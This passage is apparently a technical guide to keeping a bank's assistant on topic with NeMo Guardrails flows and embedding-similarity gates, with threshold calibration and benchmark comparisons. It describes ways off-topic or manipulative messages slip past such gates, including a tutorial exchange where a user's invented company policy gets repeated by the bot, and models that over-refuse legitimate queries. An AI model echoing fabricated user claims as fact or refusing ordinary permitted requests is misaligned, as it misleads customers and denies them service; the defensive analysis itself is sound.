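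Flows that ask questions need to handle uncertain answers. Colang's "when" keyword lets a flow branch on the customer's answer, so the lost card flow could ask whether someone stole the card and continue differently for yes and no. If a customer replies "no idea, I was asleep on the train" and the flow has no branch for uncertainty, the catch-all would probably tell them that the assistant can only help with accounts, cards, payments and fees.

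The catch-all also makes the exact wording of the label matter. Suppose the model labels a message "report missing card" but the bank's flow starts with "report lost card". Without the catch-all, the mismatch is usually harmless because the runtime shows the model the lost card flow as an example, and the model will probably still pick the right next step. With the catch-all, the customer gets a refusal. The 2023 evaluation gives some idea of how often this could happen.

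### Fixed replies and written ones

The catch-all can't stop an off-topic message that the model mislabels as a permitted request. If the model labels the message "ask about card fees", the card fees flow runs. In that flow the model writes the reply and sees the customer's whole message, so it may do whatever the message asks. The lost card flow always sends a fixed reply. If a request for a poem or a history essay is mislabeled as a lost card report, the customer gets only that reply.

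The bank could therefore give fixed replies to the requests that allow it, such as how to block a card. It can leave the model to write only where the answer varies with the question. The price is a stiffer assistant, and one that can't reassure a worried customer in its own words. (Colang can choose at random among several fixed texts, which hides the repetition a little.)

Refusals should have fixed wording too. In the transcript in NVIDIA's *Topical Rails*, a user claims that company policy allows cooking in the kitchen and includes two apple pie recipes, then asks for the first recipe. The bot declines but adds that "the company does allow the use of the kitchen for cooking". The model seems to have written that refusal itself and repeated the user's claim as company policy. A bank would not want its assistant to confirm a policy that a customer made up while declining a request.

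### Matching by embeddings alone

The toolkit can also label a message without calling the model, by taking the label from the most similar stored example. NVIDIA's *Configuration YAML Schema Reference* shows three options for this in the dialog rails section of the configuration file. By default, `embeddings_only` is false, and `embeddings_only_similarity_threshold` and `embeddings_only_fallback_intent` are null (unset). The bank would set all three.

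```yaml
rails:
  dialog:
    user_messages:
      embeddings_only: true
      embeddings_only_similarity_threshold: 0.6
      embeddings_only_fallback_intent: "ask about something else"
```

The 0.6 is a placeholder. A message is labeled with the fallback intent when no example reaches the threshold, and the bank needs a flow for that intent.

```text
define flow decline unmatched requests
  user ask about something else
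  bot decline other requests
```

Leaving out any one of these pieces reopens the gap. With `embeddings_only` on and no threshold, presumably no score is too low, so NeMo Guardrails gives a request for a poem the label of the closest banking example. The customer might then receive instructions for blocking a card. That reply would only be silly, but a flow that actually blocked the card would be a real nuisance.

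If a threshold is set without a fallback intent, the model works out the label for any message below the threshold in the usual way. *UserMessagesConfig*, NVIDIA's reference for a related package with the same three options, describes this behavior. So despite the option's name, exactly the messages that resemble nothing on the bank's list would go to the model for a label, and without a catch-all the model would also choose the next step.

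The fallback intent needs its own flow because it is only a label. If no flow starts with "ask about something else", the runtime has no next step for it and calls the model again. Keeping the catch-all flow as well has no downside, and it handles any canonical form that someone adds without a flow.

Used this way, the toolkit contains a semantic similarity gate, with a flow attached to each accepted request. The labels always come from the bank's own list, so the model can no longer invent one, such as "report missing card", that leaves a customer without help. Refusing a request also requires no model call. However, the model no longer interprets each message in the context of the conversation. The labeling prompt includes the earlier turns, but the similarity search presumably uses only the latest message, so "and how much is that?" would probably match nothing useful.

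### Calls, cost and delay

Rebedea and colleagues say their three-stage process has about three times the latency and cost of a normal call that only writes a reply. Each stage needs the result of the one before, so the calls can't run in parallel. The longer prompts add slightly more.

The cost triples when the model does all three jobs. Fixed replies and matching flows remove some of the model calls. The stages in NVIDIA's current documentation imply the following call counts for the bank.

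| What happens to the message | Model calls |
|---|---|
| No flow matches; the model picks the next step and writes the reply | 3 |
| A flow matches and the model writes the reply | 2 |
| A flow matches and the reply is fixed | 1 |
| The catch-all declines with a fixed reply | 1 |
| Embeddings alone choose the label and a flow declines with a fixed reply | 0 |

The catch-all therefore stops off-topic requests and reduces the computation they take. Answering the poem request took three model calls, while declining it takes one short call that writes a label. Other checks add to these counts. The apple pie exchange in NVIDIA's tutorial took four calls in an assistant that also has model-based checks on its input and output.

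A builder who finds this too slow can set `single_call.enabled`, which is false by default, to true. The runtime then makes one call in which the model predicts the label, the next step and the reply together. According to NVIDIA, the next step from a matching flow still takes precedence over the one the model predicted. The catch-all should therefore still work, since it matches everything. But the model may already have written the poem, in which case the runtime discards it and the bank still pays for it. If the single call fails, the runtime goes back to separate calls, because `fallback_to_multiple_calls` is on by default.

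### The 2023 evaluation

Rebedea and colleagues tested topical rails on a public collection of banking questions sorted into 77 intents. They turned each intent into a canonical form with a simple flow, then ran 231 test messages through the system, at most three per intent. They measured how often the system found the right canonical form and how often it chose the right next step.

The evaluation also compared two ways of matching the model's label with the defined ones. An exact match requires the same wording, while a similarity match accepts a label close enough in meaning, with a threshold of 0.6. The table gives accuracy on the banking messages, with a dash for combinations that have no reported figure.

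| Model and stored examples per intent | Label, exact | Label, similarity | Next step, exact | Next step, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, all | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| text-davinci-003, three | 0.65 | – | 0.73 | – |
| text-davinci-003, one | 0.50 | – | 0.63 | – |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, all | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| llama2-13b-chat, all | 0.76 | – | 0.78 | – |
| falcon-7b-instruct, all | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
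| dolly-v2-3b, all | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

These models are old, so their figures are not a reliable guide to how a current one would do. Small differences in the table also mean little. With 231 messages, a measured accuracy of 0.77 has a margin of error of about five points, so text-davinci-003 and the open llama2-13b-chat were about equal at labeling. Some of the patterns are still large enough to matter to a builder.

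Storing more examples per intent improved accuracy. With one example per intent, text-davinci-003 labeled half the messages correctly, compared with 77% when it had all the examples. Rebedea and colleagues conclude that a builder needs at least three per canonical form. Accuracy with three was still 12 points lower than with all the examples, which suggests treating three, the number in the bank's configuration above, as a minimum.

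The next-step figures are almost always higher than the label figures, probably because the model sometimes wrote a label that matched no flow and then worked out the right next step from the example flows in its prompt. The 2023 design falls back to the model in such cases, which helped here, and adding a catch-all refusal removes that benefit.

A catch-all that requires exact wording refuses more legitimate messages the more often the model invents labels. The gpt-3.5-turbo figures allow a rough estimate of how often that happens. Similarity matching can only change the result when the model's label isn't on the list, because a listed label already matches itself. It raised accuracy from 0.38 to 0.73, so the model must have invented labels for at least 35 of every 100 messages. An exact-wording catch-all would have refused all of them, though every one was a legitimate banking question.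 For text-davinci-003, the same calculation gives at least 5 in 100.

Rebedea and colleagues recommend similarity matching for models that vary their labels like this, and they note that the threshold then becomes important. NVIDIA's current configuration reference lists no such option for labels that the model writes, only the embeddings-only settings, which bypass the model. Newer models probably copy the listed labels more faithfully than gpt-3.5-turbo did, but a bank shouldn't assume so. It can check by running a few hundred in-scope messages with the catch-all on and counting the refusals.

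The model text-davinci-003 did better on a second dataset, of small talk, which had 76 intents. It labeled 89% of the 226 test messages correctly. Rebedea and colleagues describe the small-talk intents as broad and the banking intents as finer-grained. Finer distinctions are presumably harder to label, and a bank's near-scope cases depend on them, such as the distinction between a question about a mortgage payment and a request for mortgage advice.

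Every message in both datasets belonged to an intent that the system had flows for, so the figures measure how well the toolkit sorts permitted requests by intent, not whether it refuses off-topic ones.

### What the current release supports

The newest version listed in NVIDIA's *Release Notes* is 0.24.1. The toolkit now has two engines that can run the same configuration, but only one of them runs dialog flows.

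The full engine, LLMRails, supports both versions of Colang, 1.0 and 2.x, and every type of dialog flow. The newer engine, IORails, is faster and concentrates on checking inputs, outputs and the model's use of outside tools. It accepts only Colang 1.0 configurations and, according to NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*, "runs no dialog flows". It can still keep a conversation on topic through an input check that uses a separate topic-control model trained by NVIDIA, but the bank's flows and catch-all need LLMRails.

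The examples above use Colang 1.0 and won't work unchanged in version 2, which NVIDIA's documentation still labeled "2.0.0-beta" in October 2025. Colang 2's standard library, described in NVIDIA's *Fundamental Core Flows*, has a flow called `user said something` that matches any message and could be the basis for a catch-all. The features that call the model are also library flows, and builders have to activate automated intent detection explicitly. A bank that uses Colang 2 should therefore test its defaults from scratch rather than rely on the earlier values of 0.9 and 1.

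Builders who use Colang 1.0 have to make sure the right engine runs. Builders originally had to switch on IORails, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.21.0. The recommended way to start the toolkit is now the `Guardrails` object, which automatically picks IORails when the configuration meets a list of conditions. Otherwise, it falls back to LLMRails and logs the reason.

According to NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support*, a configuration file with a `rails.dialog` section goes to LLMRails by default. The embeddings-only settings belong to that section, so a bank that uses them gets LLMRails by default. A bank that only writes flows might not have that section, because flows don't need to appear in the configuration file. NVIDIA states that configurations with dialog rails fall back to LLMRails, which should cover this case. But the published conditions for choosing IORails refer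 to sections of the configuration file and the input and output checks, and don't mention flows in separate Colang files.

If the wrong engine ran, the assistant would answer customers with no flows and no catch-all, and it would probably look normal until someone made an off-topic request, such as asking for a poem. The bank can rule this out by passing `use_iorails=False` when it creates the `Guardrails` object, which forces LLMRails. It can also call `IORails.unsupported_reason`, which returns nothing if the configuration passes IORails's own compatibility check. For this bank, that result would be a warning that IORails could run in place of LLMRails.

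## Building a semantic similarity gate and setting its threshold

In its embeddings-only mode, NeMo Guardrails accepts or refuses a message based on one score and one threshold. The threshold of 0.6 in the bank's configuration was a placeholder. The bank can also build such a gate without the toolkit, in a few dozen lines of code. Most of the effort goes into choosing the example requests and finding a threshold that suits them.

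### From example requests to a decision

The bank first collects example requests, using its scope statement to decide which kinds of message to accept and its support logs to see how customers word them. The logs include typing errors and half-sentences that an employee inventing examples would leave out. Staff should keep a few hundred of the logged messages off the example list so they can use them later to set the threshold.

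The bank then runs the remaining examples through an embedding model and divides each embedding by its length. Every stored embedding then has length 1, so the cosine similarity of any two is the sum of their entrywise products. The bank should also record the embedding model's name and version.

The gate then embeds each incoming message with the same model and compares its score with the threshold. If the score is below the threshold, the customer gets a fixed refusal.

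Semantic Router, an open-source library from Aurelio, implements these steps. A builder groups the examples into named routes, such as "billing". In Aurelio's documented flow, a message whose best match scores below the threshold goes to a default handler, which in a topical gate would refuse it.

Version 1.0 of the library removed the default thresholds. According to Aurelio's *Migrating from 0.x to 1.0*, the library now always picks the closest route, however weak the match, unless the builder sets a threshold. In Aurelio's example, a question about the capital of Australia used to match no route and now goes to the nearest one. A company that relied on the defaults and upgraded without setting a threshold would lose its topical gate, and probably wouldn't notice until someone asked an off-topic question.

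### Three ways to score a message

Suppose the bank has stored $n$ permitted examples with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$, and a customer's message has the embedding $m$. All the embeddings have length 1.

Nearest-example scoring is the rule behind the bank's earlier scores, which keeps only the similarity to the single closest example.

Centroid scoring first averages the examples into one point, the centroid $c$, and compares the message with that:

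$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j, \qquad s_{\text{cent}}(m) = \cos(m, c)$$

K-nearest-neighbour scoring averages the similarities to the $k$ closest examples, which form the set $N_k(m)$:

$$s_{k}(m) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(m)} \cos(m, e_j)$$

With $k = 1$, this is nearest-example scoring. If the bank also stores labelled off-topic examples, the gate can instead take a vote and accept the message when most of its $k$ nearest neighbours are permitted requests.

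Comparing a message with its nearest permitted example can give a different verdict from comparing it with the centroid of the examples. Suppose two permitted examples have embeddings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and a message has embedding (0, 1). The message's cosine similarity to the first example is 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0, and to the second it is 0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. The centroid is (0.9, 0.3), which has length √0.9 ≈ 0.95, so the message's similarity to it is 0.3 / 0.95 ≈ 0.32. With a threshold of 0.5, the gate would accept the message if it used the nearest example and reject it if it used the centroid.

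| Scoring rule | Score | Verdict at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest example | 0.60 | accepts |
| Centroid | 0.32 | refuses |
| Average of the two nearest | 0.30 | refuses |

A builder who switches rules therefore has to set the threshold again, even with the same examples and embedding model. The last two scores are close because, when $k$ covers every example, the average similarity equals the centroid score multiplied by the centroid's length. That length is 1 if all the examples are identical and shrinks as they spread out.

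A single centroid works better for a narrow product than for a bank, whose customers ask about several subjects. Suppose the bank had one example about lost cards at (1, 0) and one about fees at (0, 1). The centroid points halfway between them. A message that repeats the lost-card example word for word scores only 0.71, while a message halfway between the two subjects, which may be about neither, scores 1.

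A gate can use a separate centroid for each topic. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) gives each intent several centroids and estimates a radius for each from the training messages grouped around it. The gate accepts a message that falls within the radius of at least one centroid. A topic that customers describe in many ways can then cover a wider region than a topic with one standard wording.

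Nearest-example scoring handles a varied list well, but one careless entry can let in a whole neighbouring subject. "Can you write me a letter confirming my balance?" is a reasonable request to a bank, but storing it as an example might let in requests for cover letters. Averaging over the $k$ nearest examples reduces this risk, because the next closest examples to a cover letter request would be about balances rather than letters. However, averaging also penalizes rare topics. If the list has two examples about bereavement and $k$ is 5, three unrelated examples lower the score of a message from a customer whose mother has died. For a short list that someone at the bank has read through, the nearest example is probably the better starting point.

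Some libraries score by distance instead, where a smaller number means a closer match. One Rust router library, whose source code is on docs.rs, can use the minimum, average or sum of the distances to the matched examples, with a default threshold of 0.5. Cosine distance is usually one minus cosine similarity, so a distance of 0.4 corresponds to a similarity of 0.6. Copying a distance threshold of 0.4 into a product that expects a similarity therefore makes the gate much looser, while copying a similarity threshold of 0.4 into one that expects a distance makes it stricter.

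### Why a threshold belongs to one embedding model

Some embedding models map nearly all texts to similar directions, so even unrelated sentences get a high cosine similarity. *High-Level Text Preprocessing for Semantic Similarity Analysis of Discursive Texts* (2026) notes that, for this reason, sentence embeddings often produce scores in a narrow range, although cosine similarity can in theory run from −1 to 1.

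In its September 2026 test of five models, API7 recorded how high ordinary messages scored against short lists of forbidden examples. It used the same English messages and lists for every model.

| Embedding model | Highest score, unrelated subject | Highest score, related subject |
|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.198 | 0.462 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.228 | 0.498 |
| qwen3-embedding-8b | 0.459 | 0.657 |
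| bge-m3 | 0.480 | 0.629 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.542 | 0.676 |

A blocklist threshold of 0.55 would refuse none of these ordinary messages with text-embedding-3-large but 55% of them with gemini-embedding-001. The allowlist threshold of 0.3 that API7 uses for its support assistant works with text-embedding-3-small, but with gemini-embedding-001 it would probably admit a lot of unrelated traffic.

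Thresholds aren't portable between models from the same vendor either. Semantic Router's old default for OpenAI's models was 0.3, while Aurelio's *Threshold Optimization* puts suitable thresholds for OpenAI's older text-embedding-ada-002 at roughly 0.5 to 0.8. WSO2 nevertheless ships a single default of 0.65 for OpenAI, Mistral and Azure. The same problem arises when matching source code. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) calibrates a separate threshold for each model after finding a 1.73-fold spread.

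Similarity scores can also drop when a customer writes in a different language from the stored examples. In API7's test of text-embedding-3-large, the typical unwanted message scored 0.487 when the message and the list were both in English, 0.378 when the message was in Chinese and the list in English, and 0.463 when both were in Chinese. API7 tested forbidden lists, where lower scores let more unwanted messages through. On an allowlist, the same drop would turn customers away for writing in their own language, so the bank should store examples in each language it serves and check the scores for each language separately.

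The embedding model is therefore part of the gate's configuration. If the vendor retires the model or the bank picks a cheaper one, the bank has to embed every example again and repeat the calibration.

### Close in subject, different in permission

Even a well-chosen threshold can't handle the question about the father's account, because permission often depends on a word or two. A bank would answer "How do I cancel my card?" and "How do I cancel my husband's card?" very differently.

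*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) shows that a similarity score can stay high when a small edit reverses the meaning. The audited software had a guard meant to detect when a rewrite changed an instruction's meaning. It raised an alarm if similarity to the original fell below 0.60. Frias tested the guard on 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, and it caught none of them. The lowest similarity score was 0.832. One rewrite, which scored 0.9608, changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it.

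A topical gate's task is easier than that guard's. "Block my card" and "Don't block my card" are both bank business, so it hardly matters that their embeddings are close. But Frias's result does matter for near-scope requests, where the words that determine whether a request is on topic make up a small part of the message.

The embeddings did hold some of the missing information. When Frias compared pairs that shared about the same amount of wording, the two strongest of nine embedding configurations separated reversals from paraphrases fairly well. Their AUROC was 0.79 to 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. But a gate has only one threshold, and the best cutoff for pairs with much shared wording typically differed by 0.26 from the best cutoff for pairs with little. At five cutoffs taken from existing software and guidance, balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies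 on the two classes, never rose above 0.70. Frias acknowledges that the study is limited, with ten pairs per condition and a single annotator. Still, the mechanism is simple enough that a bank should expect the same problem, and should test pairs like the two card questions before trusting any threshold to separate them.

### Setting the threshold from held-out messages

The messages that staff put aside at the start show how low a legitimate request can score. The bank scores each of them against the list, decides what share of in-scope messages it can bear to refuse, and reads off the threshold. With $n$ held-out messages and a tolerated share $\alpha$, it sorts the scores from lowest to highest and sets

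$$t = s_{(i)}, \qquad i = \lfloor \alpha\,(n+1) \rfloor$$

where $s_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th lowest score and the brackets mean rounding down. A new in-scope message from the same population then has a chance of about $i/(n+1)$ of falling below the threshold.

Suppose the bank has 200 held-out messages and tolerates 2% false refusals. Then $i$ is 4, because 0.02 × 201 is 4.02. If the five lowest scores are 0.31, 0.38, 0.41, 0.44 and 0.47 (invented), the threshold is 0.44. In code, with embeddings already scaled to length 1, the scoring and calibration take a few lines:

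```python
import numpy as np

def score(message, examples):      # examples: one row per embedding
    return float(np.max(examples @ message))

def pick_threshold(held_out_scores, tolerated_share):
    scores = np.sort(held_out_scores)
    i = int(tolerated_share * (len(scores) + 1))
    if i < 1:
        raise ValueError("too few held-out messages for this target")
    return scores[i - 1]
```

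This method needs no off-topic messages, which helps because nobody can collect a fair sample of everything customers might ask. But it can't show how many off-topic messages get through, so the bank has to measure that separately. If too many do, the bank needs better examples or a second check, since raising the threshold would exceed the 2%.

A threshold set using 200 messages is only rough. Its true rate of false refusals could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 4.4%. With 2,000 messages, the range narrows to about 1.4% to 2.7%.

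Staff should read the three held-out messages that scored below 0.44. If one is "mum passed away need to close her acct", the list lacks an example about bereavement, and adding the message to the list is better than lowering the threshold for everybody. The message then can't stay in the held-out set, because it would match itself.

The source of the held-out messages matters at least as much as their number. Frias tried to repair the failing guard by combining cosine similarity with a measure of shared words, fitting the combination on one set of texts and testing it on two others written in different sessions. Its balanced accuracy was 0.750 on one and 0.533, close to guessing, on the other. Likewise, if one employee writes both the bank's examples and its test messages, a good result may not hold for anyone else's wording, so real customer messages are the safest choice.

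In Aurelio's demonstration of automatic fitting, the older Semantic Router started with a threshold of 0.5 on each of four routes (politics, chitchat, mathematics and biology) and got 34.85% of 66 test messages right. The library's `fit` function then moved the thresholds to between 0.05 and 0.32, and accuracy rose to 89.39%. Aurelio measured both figures on the same messages it used for the fitting, so the second may overstate accuracy on new messages.

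Those 66 messages also include only seven that belong to no route. An accuracy of 89.39% is 59 out of 66, so a router that sorted the other 59 messages perfectly and never refused anything would have scored the same. The result may well be a real improvement in sorting, but it is no evidence that the fitted thresholds keep off-topic messages out.

In version 1.0, the library instead learns a curve that converts a raw score into the probability that the top route is right, so a threshold of 0.9 is supposed to mean a 90% chance. Aurelio advises fitting the curve on held-out queries and warns that fitting it on the stored examples would produce high probabilities only for near-perfect scores. A probability is easier for a manager to discuss than a cosine, but it is accurate only if the fitting set has about the same mix of in-scope and off-topic messages as the live traffic.

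After choosing a candidate threshold, the bank can run the gate on live traffic without letting it refuse anything. API7's gateway has a monitor mode for this, which logs the score of every screened request, the threshold and the embedding model. API7 considers it a mistake to count only the requests the gate would have blocked, because that count is zero both when the threshold is just below every score and when the gate never ran. The log omits the text of the messages, so a bank that wants to read the requests it would have refused needs to record them separately. API7 also warns against testing a whole pasted conversation, because embedding it as one text may give a different score.

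### How base rates change what a refusal means

Suppose 10,000 messages reach the bank's gate and 2% of them, 200, are off-topic. The gate catches 90% of those and wrongly refuses 5% of the 9,800 in-scope messages. That makes 180 correct refusals and 490 wrong ones, so only 27% of the refused messages are off-topic.

With $q$ for the off-topic share, $R$ for the share of off-topic messages caught and $r$ for the rate of false refusals, the precision of refusals is

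$$\text{precision} = \frac{qR}{qR + (1-q)\,r}$$

The same gate looks very different as $q$ changes.

| Off-topic share of 10,000 messages | Correct refusals | Wrong refusals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

A vendor's demonstration often resembles the last row, with equal numbers of on-topic and off-topic requests, whereas a bank's app probably resembles one of the first two. If 2% of requests were off-topic, the bank would have to cut its false refusal rate to about 1.8% for half of its refusals to be correct. A false refusal rate of 5% is too high for most products of this kind.

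The chance of an error also grows over a conversation. If each message had an independent 5% chance of being wrongly refused, a customer who sent five messages would have a 23% chance of at least one wrongful refusal.

When nearly three in four refused messages come from people with ordinary banking questions, the fixed refusal should invite them to rephrase and tell them how to reach a person.

### GQR-Bench

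*Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models* (Šléher, Brach and colleagues, 2025) contains the broadest published comparison of similarity gates with other methods. Its benchmark, GQR-Bench, is built around a hypothetical assistant that handles law, finance and healthcare. A method must send each permitted query to the right domain and reject everything else.

Each permitted domain comes from one public dataset, with about 9,600 queries for training, 2,400 for validation and 3,000 for testing. The outside queries come from seven more datasets, which the methods see only during the test:

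- Jigsaw, toxic comments (3,214 messages)
- OLID, offensive language (860)
- HateXplain, hate speech (5,935)
- dk_hate, offensive text in Danish (329)
- a Slovak hate-speech dataset (959)
- Web Questions, general factual questions (2,032)
- a set of machine-learning questions (128)

In-domain accuracy counts a query only if the method accepts it and picks the right domain. Outside accuracy is the plain average of the seven rejection rates, so the 128 machine-learning questions weigh as much as the 5,935 hate-speech messages. The headline figure, the GQR-Score, is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low:

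$$\text{GQR-Score} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Acc}_{\text{in}} \cdot \text{Acc}_{\text{out}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{in}} + \text{Acc}_{\text{out}}}$$

The last column of the table gives the time per query in milliseconds, and the others give percentages. The two middle columns show how often harmless off-topic questions were rejected.

| Method | In-domain | Outside, average | Web | Machine learning | GQR-Score | Time |
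|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.66 | 88.00 | 90.55 | 46.09 | 91.67 | 63 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.70 | 87.85 | 90.80 | 45.31 | 91.61 | 667 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.37 | 99.82 | 99.16 | 100.00 | 41.72 | 47 |
| Semantic Router, MiniLM | 90.00 | 42.45 | 96.70 | 49.22 | 57.69 | 35 |
| Semantic Router, bge-small | 90.70 | 35.39 | 95.42 | 31.25 | 50.91 | 36 |
| WideMLP, threshold 0.99 | 84.49 | 91.25 | 99.16 | 93.75 | 87.74 | 3.6 |
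| fastText | 95.80 | 68.85 | 70.37 | 63.28 | 80.12 | 0.09 |
| bge-small + SVM | 99.42 | 71.15 | 59.69 | 96.88 | 82.94 | 1.5 |
| bge-small + XGBoost | 98.78 | 68.70 | 58.81 | 92.97 | 81.04 | 22 |
| MiniLM + XGBoost | 92.93 | 68.73 | 95.47 | 89.84 | 79.02 | 22 |
| MiniLM-L12 + small neural network | 95.17 | 59.60 | 68.45 | 32.81 | 73.23 | 1.9 |
| MiniLM + SVM | 86.06 | 63.14 | 81.89 | 94.53 | 72.84 | 2.0 |
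| Weighted word counts + XGBoost | 34.76 | 84.49 | 99.36 | 100.00 | 49.26 | 22 |
| Weighted word counts + SVM | 34.36 | 55.31 | 54.87 | 87.50 | 42.39 | 3.5 |
| BERT, multilingual | 99.90 | 19.80 | 7.28 | 0.00 | 33.05 | 3.5 |
| ModernBERT | 99.94 | 19.74 | 62.30 | 0.00 | 32.97 | 8.8 |

The first three rows are language models given a short prompt to name the domain or answer "Other". The rows from WideMLP downward are classifiers trained on the in-domain examples. WideMLP is a small neural network that uses the words in a message but ignores their order.

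### What the similarity gate got wrong

Semantic Router with MiniLM accepted and correctly routed 90.00% of in-domain queries, but it rejected only 42.45% of outside ones, compared with 88.00% for Llama 3.1 8B. Šléher and colleagues conclude that embedding similarity may be insufficient for detecting outside queries, and that looks right judging by the average alone.

The similarity gate's average is low because it let through most of the abusive text. It rejected only 23% of the toxic comments, 32% of the offensive messages and 37% of the hate speech, but a bank would normally have a separate filter for abuse. On web questions, the benchmark's closest match to a customer asking a bank for a poem, the gate rejected 96.70% and Llama 3.1 8B rejected 90.55%. On machine-learning questions the two were about level, with the gate rejecting 63 of 128 and Llama 59. In these results, a simple similarity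 gate handled harmless off-topic requests roughly as well as a language model from 2024, but it mishandled 10% of legitimate queries, compared with about 4% for the language model.

Šléher and colleagues attribute the weak rejection to the lack of training examples for outside text. That can't fully explain it, because the gate had no examples of web questions either. Language may account for some of it, since a mostly English embedding model probably gives unreliable scores for Danish and Slovak (40% and 20% rejected). The configuration label "s=5, t=0.5" suggests five example queries per domain and a threshold of 0.5, and there is no sign that other values were tested. The comparison therefore shows how one plausible setting of a similarity gate performs, and a better setting may exist.

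Some of the SVM and XGBoost classifiers in the table use the same embedding models as Semantic Router. With bge-small, an SVM trained on thousands of examples routed 99.42% of in-domain queries correctly and rejected 71.15% of out-of-domain ones. The router routed 90.70% correctly and rejected 35.39%, so its comparison with examples evidently didn't use all the information in the embeddings. But the SVM rejected 60% of web questions, while the router rejected 95%.

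The benchmark does not properly test near-scope requests. Law, finance and medicine are far apart, and nothing in the seven outside sets is as close to finance as a request for a mortgage recommendation is to a question about a mortgage payment.

### The WideMLP threshold sweep

WideMLP predicts a probability for each domain and rejects the query when none reaches the threshold. This threshold applies to a trained classifier's confidence rather than to cosine similarity, but moving it has the same effect. Of the benchmark's results, the threshold sweep shows the trade-off most clearly.

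| Threshold | In-domain | Outside, average | Web | Machine learning | GQR-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 93.67 | 73.33 | 92.91 | 84.38 | 82.26 |
| 0.90 | 90.91 | 80.39 | 95.57 | 89.84 | 85.33 |
| 0.99 | 84.49 | 91.25 | 99.16 | 93.75 | 87.74 |

The GQR-Score is highest at a threshold of 0.99 because it weighs in-domain and outside accuracy equally. A bank with 2% off-topic traffic should give in-domain accuracy more weight, and for such a bank, 0.99 is the worst of the three thresholds. Over 10,000 messages, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.99 would catch about 36 more of the 200 off-topic messages if the bank's traffic behaved like the benchmark's average, or about 12 more if its off-topic messages resembled the web questions. It would also refuse about 900 customers whom the gate handled correctly at 0.75.

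The differences in query time matter less than they appear to in the table. Šléher and colleagues ran the local models on one server with two graphics cards, where Semantic Router took 35 milliseconds and Llama 3.1 8B took 63. No customer would notice that difference, because the answer itself takes a second or more to write. GPT-4o-mini, which they called over the internet, took 667 milliseconds. Sending it 256 queries together cut that to 39 milliseconds each, but a customer's messages arrive one at a time.

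### The Llama Guard and NeMo rows

GQR-Bench also includes two guardrail products already in use. Neither assigns queries to a domain, so Šléher and colleagues report only how often each accepted in-domain queries and rejected out-of-domain ones.

| Guardrail | In-domain accepted | Outside rejected, average | Web | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails + GPT-4o-mini | 72.57 | 88.11 | 57.19 | 79.69 |
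| NeMo Guardrails + Llama 3.2 3B | 91.80 | 42.12 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| NeMo Guardrails + Llama 3.1 8B | 99.04 | 20.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 34.21 (doubtful) | 34.21 | 2.31 | 0.00 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 22.56 (doubtful) | 22.56 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The same two Llama Guard scores, 34.21 and 22.56, appear in both the table of in-domain queries accepted and the table of outside queries rejected. The outside scores are sound because they equal the averages of the seven datasets. The in-domain scores are probably a copying error, since the GQR-bench leaderboard in *Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models* leaves in-domain accuracy blank for both models and lists these numbers only as outside scores. Šléher and colleagues' claim that Llama Guard recognizes legitimate queries poorly therefore has little support.

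Llama Guard's near-zero scores on web and machine-learning questions are believable, and they don't count against it, because it is a harm filter and those questions are harmless. It did reject over 90% of HateXplain.

The NeMo rows need a different caution because, according to the paper's supplement, Šléher and colleagues ran the toolkit as a single input check that prompts a language model, without its dialog flows, canonical forms or example requests. One sentence of the prompt limits the assistant to law, healthcare and finance. About a dozen safety rules follow, and the prompt ends by asking whether to block the message "due to safety violations". The smaller models seem to have answered that question literally. Llama 3.1 8B rejected none of the web questions under this prompt, but it rejected 90.55% of them when the prompt simply asked for the domain.

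The same prompt forbids messages that share sensitive or personal information. Patients describing their symptoms do exactly that, which may explain why GPT-4o-mini turned away more than a quarter of the in-domain queries. The rows measure how three language models responded to a muddled instruction, and an assessor shouldn't cite them as evidence about topical rails. (The leaderboard adds its own confusion. For the NeMo rows, GQR-bench lists the average over the five abusive datasets in the column for all seven, which lifts GPT-4o-mini from 88.11 to 95.97.)

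### The 2026 rerun with newer models

The 2025 language-model results are out of date. Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing*, tested 22 open-weight models on the same benchmark. Google's Gemma 3 27B did best, with a GQR-Score of 96.01. It handled 94.69% of in-domain queries correctly and rejected 94.49% of web questions and 99.22% of machine-learning questions. Llama 3.1 8B had failed on about half of the machine-learning questions. Gemma 3 12B, less than half the size of the 27B model, scored 95.57. The paper describes out-of-domain accuracy as weighted by dataset size, but the reported numbers match the unweighted average, so they are comparable with those from 2025.

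Several smaller models failed by refusing too much. Llama 3.2 3B rejected 99.97% of off-topic queries but handled only 18.11% of in-domain ones correctly. The figures for IBM's Granite 4 Tiny were 99.75% and 37.29%. Testing with only off-topic queries would have made these models look like nearly perfect gates.

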